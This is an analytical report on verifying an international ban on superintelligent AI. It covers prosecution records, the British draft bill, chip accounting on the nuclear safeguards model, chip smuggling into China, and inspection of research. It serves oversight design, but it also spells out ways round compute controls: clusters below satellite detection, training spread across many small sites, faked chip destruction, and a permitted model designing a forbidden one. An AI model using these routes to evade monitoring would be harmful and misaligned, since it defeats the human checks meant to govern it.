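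Nobody really knows whether trafficking itself fell. Kelley and Simmons measured laws. They cite one study, by Frank and Simmons, suggesting that strict enforcement makes trafficking routes between countries less likely, but a country can pass a law without enforcing it. The number of victims is extremely uncertain. Scorecard Diplomacy's *Human Trafficking*, from a website that accompanies a later book by Kelley, gives a State Department estimate for 2002 of between 700,000 and 4 million victims. In 2014 the department reported that authorities had identified 44,000 victims in the past year and that the true number could be as high as 20 million. If authorities were finding about one victim in 450, better policing could easily double the number of known victims in a year when trafficking fell. The Heritage Foundation's *How to Assess Human Trafficking in Asia* also calls for proper measurement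 of both trafficking rates and the results of anti-trafficking programmes.

An AI oversight body that published grades could therefore expect more countries to pass bans, but it should be careful not to mistake those laws for a drop in AI development. Kelley and Simmons argue that grades work when the government receiving them respects the grader. Small states may well care about a bad grade from a body led by the United States and China, but it is harder to see whose grades could embarrass those two governments.

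### Why prosecution counts are ambiguous

If a country reports no prosecutions in the first five years of its ban, the penalties may have deterred everyone. Several developers may also have broken the law while the police had nobody who could recognise an illegal training run, or prosecutors may have known and the government told them to leave a national champion alone.

This problem is worse because few organisations can build a dangerous system. In the earlier example, 20 such organisations each have a 2% chance of breaking the ban in a given year, which gives an average of two violations over five years. If the police detected half of all violations and prosecutors charged every offender found, there would still be a 37% chance of no prosecutions in that time. If the police detected only one in ten, the chance would be 82%. Five years without a prosecution therefore do little to distinguish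 a country where everyone obeys the ban from one that misses nine violations in ten.

A rise in prosecutions is also hard to interpret, because it can mean that the law is working better. If developers commit 100 minor offences a year and inspectors catch 10%, there will be 10 prosecutions. If better inspection then halves the number of offences and raises the detection rate to 30%, there will be 15 prosecutions, a 50% increase.

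King's College London's *Countries that have prosecuted WMD export control violators* (2015) says that counting prosecutions cannot show how effective a country's export controls are, but it treats a working system of judicial enforcement as a prerequisite for effective controls. So an oversight body should check whether a state could bring a case if it needed to, including whether it has prosecutors with technical advisers and whether any case has reached a court.

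The oversight body should also ask for the records that come before a prosecution. If inspectors referred 12 suspected violations and prosecutors dropped all of them, either the referrals were poor or the prosecutors were unwilling, and the files should help to show which. If a country with tens of thousands of AI chips had no referrals, it would be more likely that inspectors were missing violations. With the government's permission, the oversight body could test this directly by sending people with a suspicious story to rent computing power, then comparing the number of suppliers that reported them with the number that should have.

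The kind of case matters as well. In countries' records, FATF often found money laundering cases against criminals who had laundered their own proceeds, usually in simple schemes, but rarely found significant numbers of cases against professionals who launder money for others. Its current assessments put more weight on the areas of highest risk, rather than those where it considers convictions easier to secure. In *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), for instance, FATF tells Bolivia to increase prosecutions "in line with the country's risks". Under an AI ban, ten convictions of universities for failing to declare small clusters would raise the number of convictions but provide almost no information about the leading developers.

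### What the British offences would put on record

ControlAI's draft Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill shows what kinds of record a ban might produce. It gives prosecutors two routes to the main offence, one of which is to prove intent using research plans, emails and board minutes. Some companies say openly that they want to build superintelligence, but they would probably change their language before the law took effect. They would also deny that their system met the draft's definition of superintelligence. Prosecutors could more easily show that a company had set out to improve a precursor skill, such as attacking computer networks, and proving that aim is enough for the offence.

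The prosecution can instead prove recklessness. It must show a substantial risk that the work could lead to ASI, and that the developer ignored the risk or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. The draft makes the substantial risk much easier to prove, because the court presumes it if the work resulted in a "material improvement" in a precursor skill. For example, a company might train a model to write better software and find that it has also become better at breaking into networks without help. That might be enough for the presumption, but prosecutors would still have to prove that carrying on was unreasonable.

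The draft defines a material improvement as an increase that an expert in testing AI would consider meaningful. That definition formally applies only to the section on safety precautions, but a court would probably use it for the offence too. The draft doesn't make clear whether a developer could rebut the presumption, although it does allow evidence to the contrary under a separate provision, by which breaking the prescribed precautions can establish recklessness.

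Under these rules, results from tests run before and after training would matter a great deal. They are potentially a good indicator, because an oversight body could use them to follow precursor skills across companies and over time. But they are also evidence for the prosecution. The court must consider whether a developer failed to act on warnings or test results, so a company worried about prosecution might run fewer tests, or easier ones.

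A self-reporting scheme is meant to reduce that fear. The Home Secretary would have to create it to protect people who report accidental results, provided they had taken the prescribed precautions, and to reduce the liability of those who inform on others before coming under investigation. Competition authorities have broken up many cartels with similar offers. The timing needs fixing, because the offences would take effect three months after the bill became law, while the Home Secretary would have six months to set up the scheme. Developers could spend three months facing life imprisonment without that protection.

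Under the draft, a court could also treat anyone partly responsible for a company's offence, or anyone who took part in the work, as having committed the offence themselves. To rely on the draft's defence, individuals would have to show that they did not intend to take part in such work, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Employees would therefore have good reason to keep copies of legal advice and written objections.

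| Part of the draft | Records it would generate | Value as an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional development | Charges, research plans, board minutes | Low as a count, because cases would be rare; the files could reveal how violators work |
| Reckless development | Test results, risk assessments, records of precautions | High if inspectors can repeat the tests |
| Self-reporting | Accident reports and information about other developers | Useful beside inspectors' findings; a fall could mean fewer accidents or more fear |
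| Corporate and individual liability | Convictions by seniority, fines, forfeited models | Shows whether enforcement reaches the people in charge |
| Duties on suppliers of computing power | Customer registers, returns on capacity, reports of suspected offences | Probably the most useful, since returns arrive regularly and inspectors can check them |

An international body could have difficulty getting these records. The draft allows information from suppliers and inspections to be used only for functions under the Act and for criminal investigations. It lets ministers share their annual international report with relevant international organisations, subject to safeguards, so an oversight body might receive a summary without the registers behind it. A treaty would need to set out explicitly what access the body has to the records.

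### Whether criminal penalties would deter anyone

There is a fairly strong case that criminal penalties would deter researchers. People who can build frontier AI can usually find well-paid lawful work, so they would be risking life in prison for work they don't need. A large project also needs many researchers, and any of them could report it to the authorities. But some researchers believe that superintelligence would do enormous good, or that someone else will build it anyway, and they might move abroad. Criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. If that chance is tiny, raising the maximum from 20 years to life probably adds little deterrence.

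Severe penalties could also deter cautious researchers more than reckless ones. Good intentions are no defence under the British draft, so someone who improves a model's hacking skills to study the danger may still be guilty of intentional development. A cautious researcher may avoid the whole area, including legal work.

The fine alone may be too small to deter firms. A company with a worldwide turnover of £40 billion would face a maximum fine of £4 billion. If it thought the chance of conviction was 10%, the expected fine would be £400 million, or 1% of a year's turnover. That is not much if its directors expect superintelligence to transform the economy. Forfeiture is a greater threat, because the company would lose the model it broke the law to build. Its directors could also go to prison, and its banks, insurers and chip suppliers would be reluctant to support an openly criminal project.

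Criminalisation would probably affect such companies most, and it would do so without any trials. The signs would be cancelled data centres, abandoned research programmes and changes in company accounts. A firm might also cancel a project for lack of money, so the oversight body would still have to find out why.

A ban is hardest to enforce against state programmes. The main British offences would bind the Crown, so they would apply to the government's own work. But the Home Secretary would authorise the inspections, and a government that had secretly decided to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to prosecute the people it had hired to do it.

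An international court might help here. Pearce argues in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* that people designing an AI treaty should study the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates deal mainly with governments, whereas companies do much of the development of frontier AI. Pearce also worries that a company could develop AI illegally in one country and profit from it in another, and thinks national regulators could not be expected to follow a company's work everywhere.

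Pearce recommends borrowing the ICC's principle of complementarity, under which the court takes a case only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to deal with it genuinely. Applied to AI, this would leave ordinary cases to national courts and give an international body a reason to examine a country that never prosecuted anyone. Pearce also points to ICC members' duty to cooperate with investigations, which matters because the chips, researchers and company managers may all be in different countries.

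He acknowledges limits to the comparison. The ICC can try people but not companies, its crimes are widely seen as far worse than building a forbidden model, and states are unlikely to give an international criminal court power over AI. His argument is about how to organise enforcement, and he offers no evidence that the ICC has deterred the crimes it tries. The United States and China have not joined the court in the more than two decades since it opened. Unless both accepted the jurisdiction of an AI court, it would have little power over the state programmes that matter most.

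## What counts of chips, power and training runs show

Even if a government shields its own secret AI project from prosecutors, it still has to supply the project with chips and electricity, which are easier to measure than its intentions. Nuclear inspectors have used a method called material accounting for decades. They work out how much nuclear material a state should have, compare that with what they find, and ask about any difference. The method could suit AI because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few factories can make.

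### Keeping the accounts

Under the MIRI draft, each state would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find every cluster on its territory above the 16-chip limit, bring it into a declared facility, and send the Coalition Technical Body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues expect large data centres to stay in place and in private hands, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

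Inspectors would add new chips to the accounts at the factory and follow them through fabrication, packaging, testing and sale until someone installed them at a declared site. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of eight verification proposals, describes this as feasible today because the supply chain depends on so few companies. ASML alone makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the processors, and three firms make the memory that goes with them. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

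Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. A broken chip would stay on the books until inspectors certified its destruction, because pretending to scrap chips would be an easy way to stock a hidden cluster. With those records, an inspector can work out what a country should have:

expected stock = opening stock + new chips + arrivals − departures − certified scrap

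Suppose a country starts the quarter with 100,000 chips, installs 30,000 new ones, exports 5,000 and scraps 2,000. It should have 123,000. If inspectors find 122,000, then 1,000 chips are missing, or 0.8% of the total. The cause might be a clerical error, a late shipment or a theft.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium. Plutonium passes through a reprocessing plant as liquid and powder, so some always seems to be missing. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, put the usual discrepancy at 0.5% to 1% of the plutonium passing through, and calculated that a state with a large plant could hide the theft of a bomb's worth within about a month. Each chip is a separate object with a serial number, so if 1,000 are missing, inspectors can identify which ones to look for.

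Inspectors can check a site's declared chip count against its electricity use. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW), so inspectors should ask why a site that declares 10,000 chips is using 15 MW. Meters can also show that chips registered as idle are running, but not whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

The MIRI draft proposes checking what the chips are doing through resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of network traffic, and reruns of declared jobs to see whether the results match. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables can restrict a cluster to running finished models. If no method gives enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stay off.

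Declarations, serial-number checks, cameras, power meters and resident inspectors could be introduced almost at once, because other industries have long used them. The tools that would make inspection less intrusive are not ready. Scher and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 study, expect controls built into the chips to need another two to five years of development before they could withstand a competent state trying to cheat unnoticed. Cryptographic proofs of what a chip has been used to train are still mostly research proposals.

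Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless think that inspectors could contain the chips they know about, because as a last resort someone can cut a building's power. This is probably technically feasible, but the host government would have to allow it, and they deliberately leave that question out of their analysis.

### Chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before anything else. They start from public data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI had also matched only about 15% of the chips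 to particular sites, although it was looking only for large buildings.

A hidden cluster's visibility depends mostly on its cooling. The table combines their findings with the time each cluster would need to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP if its chips ran at 40% of their 16-bit speed.

| H100s in the cluster | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years | Nothing unusual |
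| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | Nothing unusual; it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | Cooling towers, oddly large for the building |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | A very large building and power supply |

The 10,000-chip threshold comes from a single study, in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records also become less useful below about that size, because there are only 335 to 1,325 known data centres above 10 MW but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Cold stores and telephone exchanges run day and night too, and an owner can generate power on site and never appear in a utility's records. If someone is actively hiding, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot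 rule out secret sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The MIRI draft requires owners to declare clusters of 17 chips, but by these figures outsiders can reliably find only clusters several hundred times larger. Scher and colleagues similarly think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. To find clusters that must be declared but are too small for outsiders to detect reliably, the oversight body would depend on sales records, domestic police and people willing to report them.

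### How nuclear inspectors set their timetable

An oversight body also has to decide how often to count. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, decides how often to visit based on how fast a state could turn the material there into a bomb.

The calculation starts with the significant quantity, which the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The glossary then estimates the conversion time, which is how long it takes to turn that material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The estimate is for the worst case, in which the state already has the workshops, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the device. Conversion times are the basis for the timeliness goals, which are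 targets for how soon inspectors should notice that material is missing. The 2001 edition of the glossary sets these goals at one month, three months and a year.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
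| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors rarely measure everything, so the IAEA also sets a detection probability, the chance of noticing a theft that has happened. It aims for 90% where it wants high assurance and 20% where low assurance is enough. It usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, since each one requires an investigation. The IAEA's time limits for detecting a theft can be longer in countries where it has concluded that there are no hidden nuclear sites, because the state would have to build one before it could use the stolen material.

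Cochran found the detection goals too slow. The goal for plutonium metal is a month, but the conversion time is at most ten days. He thinks ten days is realistic because Los Alamos took nine or fewer to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. Even a month would leave too little time for diplomacy after a violation is detected, because the agency's staff have to write a report, its board has to consider it, and the Security Council has to agree on a response. He adds that inspectors visit less often than the goals imply, because the agency is short of money and member states resist. An AI oversight body that copied this system would therefore need to inspect often enough that governments have time to respond before a violator finishes.

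### The same calculation for chips

Consider the 1,000 missing chips from the earlier example, and suppose that someone has assembled them in a warehouse. Each performs about 0.99 × 10^15 operations a second at full speed, so at 40% use

1,000 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10^17 FLOP per second

10^24 / (3.96 × 10^17) ≈ 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

If the chips disappeared the day after a state updated its register, the warehouse could complete three training runs at the legal limit before the next update. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which would cut each run to 12 days. Sixteen chips would need five years for one run by the first method and two years by the second. Updating the register every 90 days is therefore often enough for the clusters that the draft leaves undeclared, but much too slow to catch a modest theft in time.

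Cameras and resident inspectors would supplement the register and ought to detect missing racks within days. But they cover only declared sites, and updating the register more often would not help if the 1,000 chips were never on it.

It also matters what the violator would have at the end of those 29 days. Eight kilograms of plutonium is a bomb, more or less, while 10^24 FLOP is about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took to train in 2025. The MIRI limit is meant to sit well below the danger, so crossing it is more like enriching uranium past the permitted level than like building a weapon. Nobody knows the real significant quantity for AI. What one can calculate is how many chips would reach any given limit within one 90-day cycle:

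chips = limit in FLOP / (0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds)

Reaching a limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about 325 H100s, and reaching 10^25 would take 3,250. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training only above 10^27, which would take 325,000. Inspectors enforcing that limit would be looking for sites on the scale of a large industrial plant, which satellites can find, while those enforcing MIRI's limit of 10^24 would be looking for something that draws a third of a megawatt. The stricter limit leaves more room for error about where the danger starts, but makes violations far harder to find.

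Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, thinks most of the nuclear verification system would carry over to AI. He considers the ways someone could obtain secret chips, including under-reporting a factory's output, building a secret factory, stealing chips from a data centre or in transit, and faking their destruction. For each, he finds at least two checks with a close nuclear precedent, such as watching a factory's gates or inspecting at short notice. His optimism depends on engineers first developing ways to check chips without exposing the owner's secrets, and on governments starting with a limited system that they can expand quickly, because every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one.

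Baker also gives a formula for how many chips inspectors would need to examine each year:

n = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Here N is the number of declared chips, M is the number a violator would need to take, p is the detection probability and F is the number of inspection rounds in a year. If all 20.2 million chips were declared and a violator took 1,000, inspectors would need about 46,500 checks per round to have a 90% chance of detecting the theft. To finish each round before the violator could finish a training run, they would have to repeat it every 29 days, which is about 580,000 checks a year.

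A larger theft is easier to spot but leaves less time to catch it. If the thief took 10,000 chips, each round would need only about 4,650 checks, but inspectors would have to do a round every three days, so the yearly total would still be about 580,000. Baker's rough estimate is that the IAEA examines 140,000 items a year, on a verification budget of about $150 million in 2022. Checking chips on this scale would be a bigger job than the IAEA's, but not absurdly so. In practice, inspectors would probably use seals and cameras to show that racks had not moved, and use sampling only to check that the seals and cameras could be trusted. Sampling can only find chips missing from the declared stock, so it would not detect a cluster that was never declared.

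### Four indicators and how they mislead

The simplest indicator to publish is the share of chips accounted for, but even a high share, such as the 99.2% in the earlier example, can leave a dangerous number of chips missing. Scher and colleagues point out that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however large the monitored stock becomes. If 99.9% of the world's 20.2 million chips were accounted for, 20,200 would still be missing, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half if they were all in one place. The oversight body should publish the missing computing capacity in H100-equivalents and the shortest time in which it could reach the limit.

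Unexplained losses are more informative, especially if the record shows how long each has gone unexplained. A late delivery usually turns up, so a thousand chips missing from the same company for six months are more worrying. The count itself can also be false. The IAEA's glossary lists tricks that its inspectors look for, including dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another site during a visit. Both tricks would work in a data centre. Inspectors should therefore make randomly chosen chips perform a calculation, since an empty case with a convincing serial number can pass a count. They should also sometimes visit several sites on the same day to catch borrowed chips.

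Like a rise in prosecutions, a rise in the number of undeclared sites found can mean more cheating or better searching. Recording each site's size and how inspectors found it would help interpret the count. If informants found every site and satellites found none, the satellites would be adding little.

Time from diversion to discovery is probably the best of the four, because it can be compared directly with the time a violator needs. A system that takes four months to notice 1,000 missing H100s cannot stop a 29-day training run. But the average is too low, because it includes only diversions that have been discovered, and those that stay hidden longest are discovered last or never. If inspectors discover five thefts after two, three, four, five and six months, the average is four months. A sixth theft discovered after three years would raise it to more than nine.

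### American export controls

The nearest thing to a real test is the US attempt to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The Commerce Department restricted sales in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it also required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. These controls are much weaker than the system in the MIRI draft, because there is no international register or routine inspection, and selling smuggled chips is legal inside China. They still show how well outsiders can count chips whose owners don't want them counted.

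Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's capacity.

The researchers made two separate estimates, one from exports and one from sales in China. For exports, they added up the chips that indictments and news investigations described as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then reduced that total for allegations that might be wrong and increased it for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light, with a median guess of 25%. For sales, they multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024,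 they used ranges of 38 to 150 dealers and about 200 to 12,000 chips each. They ran both calculations many times with random values from each range. The export estimate had a median of 530,000 and the sales estimate 700,000, and they averaged the two with more weight on the export estimate.

The agreement is encouraging, but less so than it looks, because both calculations use some of the same cases. Two alleged schemes, involving Super Micro Computer servers and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost nine tenths of the alleged diversions, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. The detection rate also comes partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and raising it from 25% to 50% would roughly halve the export-side estimate.

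Earlier estimates are roughly similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. These estimates and Epoch AI's are not independent, because the ChinaTalk figure started from the CNAS one and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS.

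The Megaspeed case is a small example of material accounting. Press reports put the company's imports at 136,000 or more Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 or so might be in China, in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for none of them having reached China. A register of serial numbers could have quickly narrowed down where they went.

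### Prosecutions and policy changes

Enforcement has picked up. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that the FBI and prosecutors brought two large cases within a week in March 2026. In the larger case, prosecutors accuse a co-founder of Super Micro and two colleagues of sending servers worth $2.5 billion towards China through Taiwan and South-East Asia. They allegedly used forged documents and dummy equipment to pass audits, much like the fake fuel assemblies that IAEA inspectors check for. In the second case, three people allegedly ordered 750 servers worth $170 million under false certificates. According to the indictment in the Super Micro case, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, about ten months before the arrests. Officials were suspicious enough to put some shipments on hold before they arrested anyone, so the date of an arrest is a poor guide to when anyone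 noticed.

Fines are an even poorer guide to chip smuggling. Fortune (2026) reported nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over twelve months for smuggling semiconductor technology to China, and added that the flow had not stopped. But about $350 million of that came from Applied Materials, which makes chip-making equipment, and Cadence, which makes chip-design software. An oversight body that judged enforcement by total fines would have counted the year as a great success, even though little of the money had to do with AI chips.

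Meanwhile, President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and the Commerce Department began reviewing licences case by case in January. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the new rule could permit sales of up to a million chips. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so legal sales may bring in more computing capacity than smugglers are thought to have brought in until then. Smuggling could well fall as a result, and someone tracking only violations would see compliance improve while China's supply of chips grew.

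### Did the controls work?

One reading is that the export controls failed. Chinese buyers got hundreds of thousands of banned chips, and Chinese developers stayed close behind American ones. Scher and colleagues put the lag at around six months in 2025. Chip companies have argued that China has advanced technology of its own, so American firms may as well compete there. The administration accepted that argument when it relaxed the controls.

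The other reading is that large-scale smuggling shows how badly China needs the chips. Some China specialists quoted in Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) argue that nobody would run an operation on that scale if a comparable chip were available at home. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China had been trained on Chinese chips. The restrictions also raised the prices buyers paid. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Before the 2025 licensing rule, China spent almost $18 billion on H20s for the equivalent of 220,000 H100s, or about $80,000 for each H100's worth of arithmetic, compared with about $18,000 for the servers in the Super Micro case. That comparison somewhat understates the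 H20's value, since it has fast memory and runs models better than its arithmetic speed suggests, but the difference is large.

The two readings are partly about different things, chips and capability. The controls very probably reduced the number of chips China has. If smuggled chips are a third of China's stock and 3% of the world's, China has about 2 million H100-equivalents out of 22 million, and it is hard to believe that its companies would have bought so few in an open market. The evidence that the controls held back China's AI capability is much weaker. They might account for all of a six-month gap or none of it. A count of the chips inside China also leaves out other ways its developers can gain capability. They can rent chips in other countries, which is generally legal and which Epoch AI leaves out of its estimate, and they can learn from published research and from the output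 of American models.

The more worrying reading is the relevant one for an AI ban, because export controls can succeed by making chips scarce and expensive, while a ban on superintelligence has to prevent even one sufficiently large project. If they were in a single cluster, 660,000 H100-equivalents could reach MIRI's limit in about an hour, and 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in any of the proposals above, in 44 days. The chips are almost certainly scattered among many owners, and if China were a founding member of a treaty, its police and customs officers would help enforce it. But the figure shows how many chips can go missing even when the world's richest government is looking for them.

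### What weakens the count

The computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues assume it falls threefold each year, and at that rate 36 H100s could do in two years' time what takes 325 today. The oversight body would have to lower its limits and search for ever smaller sites, moving further into the range where Koopmanschap and Barten's methods stop working. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips and watching known ones should still work fairly well under these conditions, but that searching for hidden ones will not.

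Better chips have a similar effect. One of Nvidia's newer B200s does the work of more than two H100s, so only seven fit under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Counting in H100-equivalents keeps the register accurate, but inspectors have fewer chips to find for the same computing power, and those chips use less electricity per operation. Inspectors who treat a 1 MW data centre as 1,000 H100s would have to revise that figure with each generation of chips.

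A violator could also spread the work across many small sites. The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a building, have connections faster than 25 gigabits a second or work together on a job. Sixty-three sites with 16 H100s each have 1,008 chips in total, but an inspector counting each site separately would find none that had to be declared. Using them together for a forbidden run would break the treaty, but the violation would show up in network traffic, not in the chip counts. Slow connections make such a run inefficient at present, but even at half the efficiency of a proper data centre, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in about two months. The draft therefore also bans research into this kind of training, though a ban on research is much harder to check by measurement.

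Chips used to run existing models matter too. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they said, reasonably, that existing models weren't capable enough for this to matter much. Leading developers now use their models for a growing share of their research, so the register could correctly list chips as running a permitted model while that model designs a forbidden one.

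Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that AI has no comparable way of detecting harmful outcomes in advance. Chips and power use can be measured this way, so records of them are worth keeping. But even if inspectors confirmed that a training run used 10^23 FLOP on 500 declared chips, they would not know what the resulting model could do.

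## What inspections, interviews and informants show

Researchers can work out a better training method on a whiteboard and may need only a few chips to test it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the new algorithms behind two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these algorithms with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft, of which Scher is also the lead author, does not require anyone to declare clusters up to twice that size. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small.

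Research of this kind can undermine a limit on training by reducing the computation needed for a given capability. According to estimates in the MIRI draft, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut that computation by a factor of 7.2, a sudden gain equal to about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. A similar advance could come with little warning.

The inspectors' job is easier because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wants to be sure an idea works needs a bigger and more visible cluster. It also helps that few people can do this work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. Criminalisation would drive most of these staff into other jobs. Scher guesses informally that effort on frontier research would fall to between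 1% and 10% of its earlier level, the equivalent of 50 to 500 of those 5,000 people. The upper figure is as large as the critical group today, although the people willing to risk prison may not be the best researchers.

### Checking a ban on research

Scher lists 28 methods that could help. Eight are for finding covert projects and twelve for watching declared organisations, such as companies that used to build frontier models. Five check what declared chips are doing, and three try to stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. These are some of the main ones:

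| Method | What it could reveal | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels | Secret projects | Cheap and unintrusive, but someone inside has to talk |
| National intelligence | Secret projects, suspicious hiring or chip rentals | AI research leaves fewer physical traces than weapons work |
| Interviews with researchers | Forbidden work since the ban began | Easy to start, but people can lie |
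| International search warrants | Notes, code and records of experiments | Intrusive, and both sides must trust the judge |
| AI review of a company's code | Forbidden methods | Inspectors must know that the AI saw all the code and that nobody fooled it |
| Resident auditors | A declared organisation's daily work | Harder for companies to accept than keeping records |
| Signed statements from several employees | Whether staff will vouch for their employer | Cheap, but ineffective against a skilled violator |
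| Review of training on declared clusters | New algorithms that someone must have researched | Covers only monitored chips |
| Screening of requests to AI models | Models doing forbidden research | Needs nearly every relevant cluster under watch |

Scher expects informants and intelligence agencies to work best for detecting covert projects, and governments could start using both quickly. He prefers automated review for declared organisations, though much of it still needs to be developed. Reviewing the code for large training runs is particularly useful. A secret team might discover a better algorithm on eight chips, but it would probably want a large cluster to use that algorithm, and inspectors already watch most large clusters. An unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

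Automating AI research would make inspectors' work harder in some ways and easier in others. At present a covert project needs experts as well as chips, and inspectors can interview experts, notice when they change jobs and hope that one of them talks. Once AI systems can do the research, a violator needs only chips and a capable model. Models are easy to copy, and small ones run on consumer hardware. But people have fewer legal and moral objections to close monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers. Scher thinks AI may be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. This would probably make inspection harder overall, because inspectors can closely monitor AI systems only on chips they know about, and the loss of human witnesses would be worst in projects they don't know about.

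### What a clean record proves

Suppose inspectors visit 60 randomly chosen sites and find no violations. If a share p of all sites is in violation, and an inspection always catches a violator, the chance that n visits all come up clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest violation rate that is still consistent with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

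If inspections of 60 randomly chosen sites find no violations, the 95% upper bound on the share of sites in violation is about 3/60, or 5%, so one site in 20 could still be in violation. Medical researchers call this calculation the rule of three.

Inspections also miss things. If each one catches a violation with probability s, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

The same 60 clean inspections are consistent with violations at up to 10% of sites if s = 50%, and at up to about half of sites if s = 10%. Doctors face the same problem with a drug that has no recorded harms, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

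Even a low violation rate may not be good enough for an AI ban. If one site in 1,000 is hiding a dangerous project, inspectors who visit 60 sites at random have only a 6% chance of visiting that one. If a visit to that site has a 50% chance of detecting the project (s = 50%), visiting all 1,000 sites once would still miss it half the time. A 97% chance of catching it would require five visits to every site, or 5,000 inspections, assuming that a failure on one visit doesn't make failure on the next more likely.

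Vets use similar calculations to show that a country's cattle are free of a disease. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024), the simplest version assumes a perfect test, animals that are all equally likely to be infected and an equal chance of testing each one. All three assumptions usually fail. When risk varies, vets can test the animals most at risk, and an oversight body could similarly visit former frontier developers more often. It would catch more violations per visit, but it could no longer apply the 3/n formula to sites in general.

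Inspectors draw their sample from a register, so none of these formulas covers unlisted sites. Violators have good reason to stay off the register, so the declared sites are probably the most compliant.

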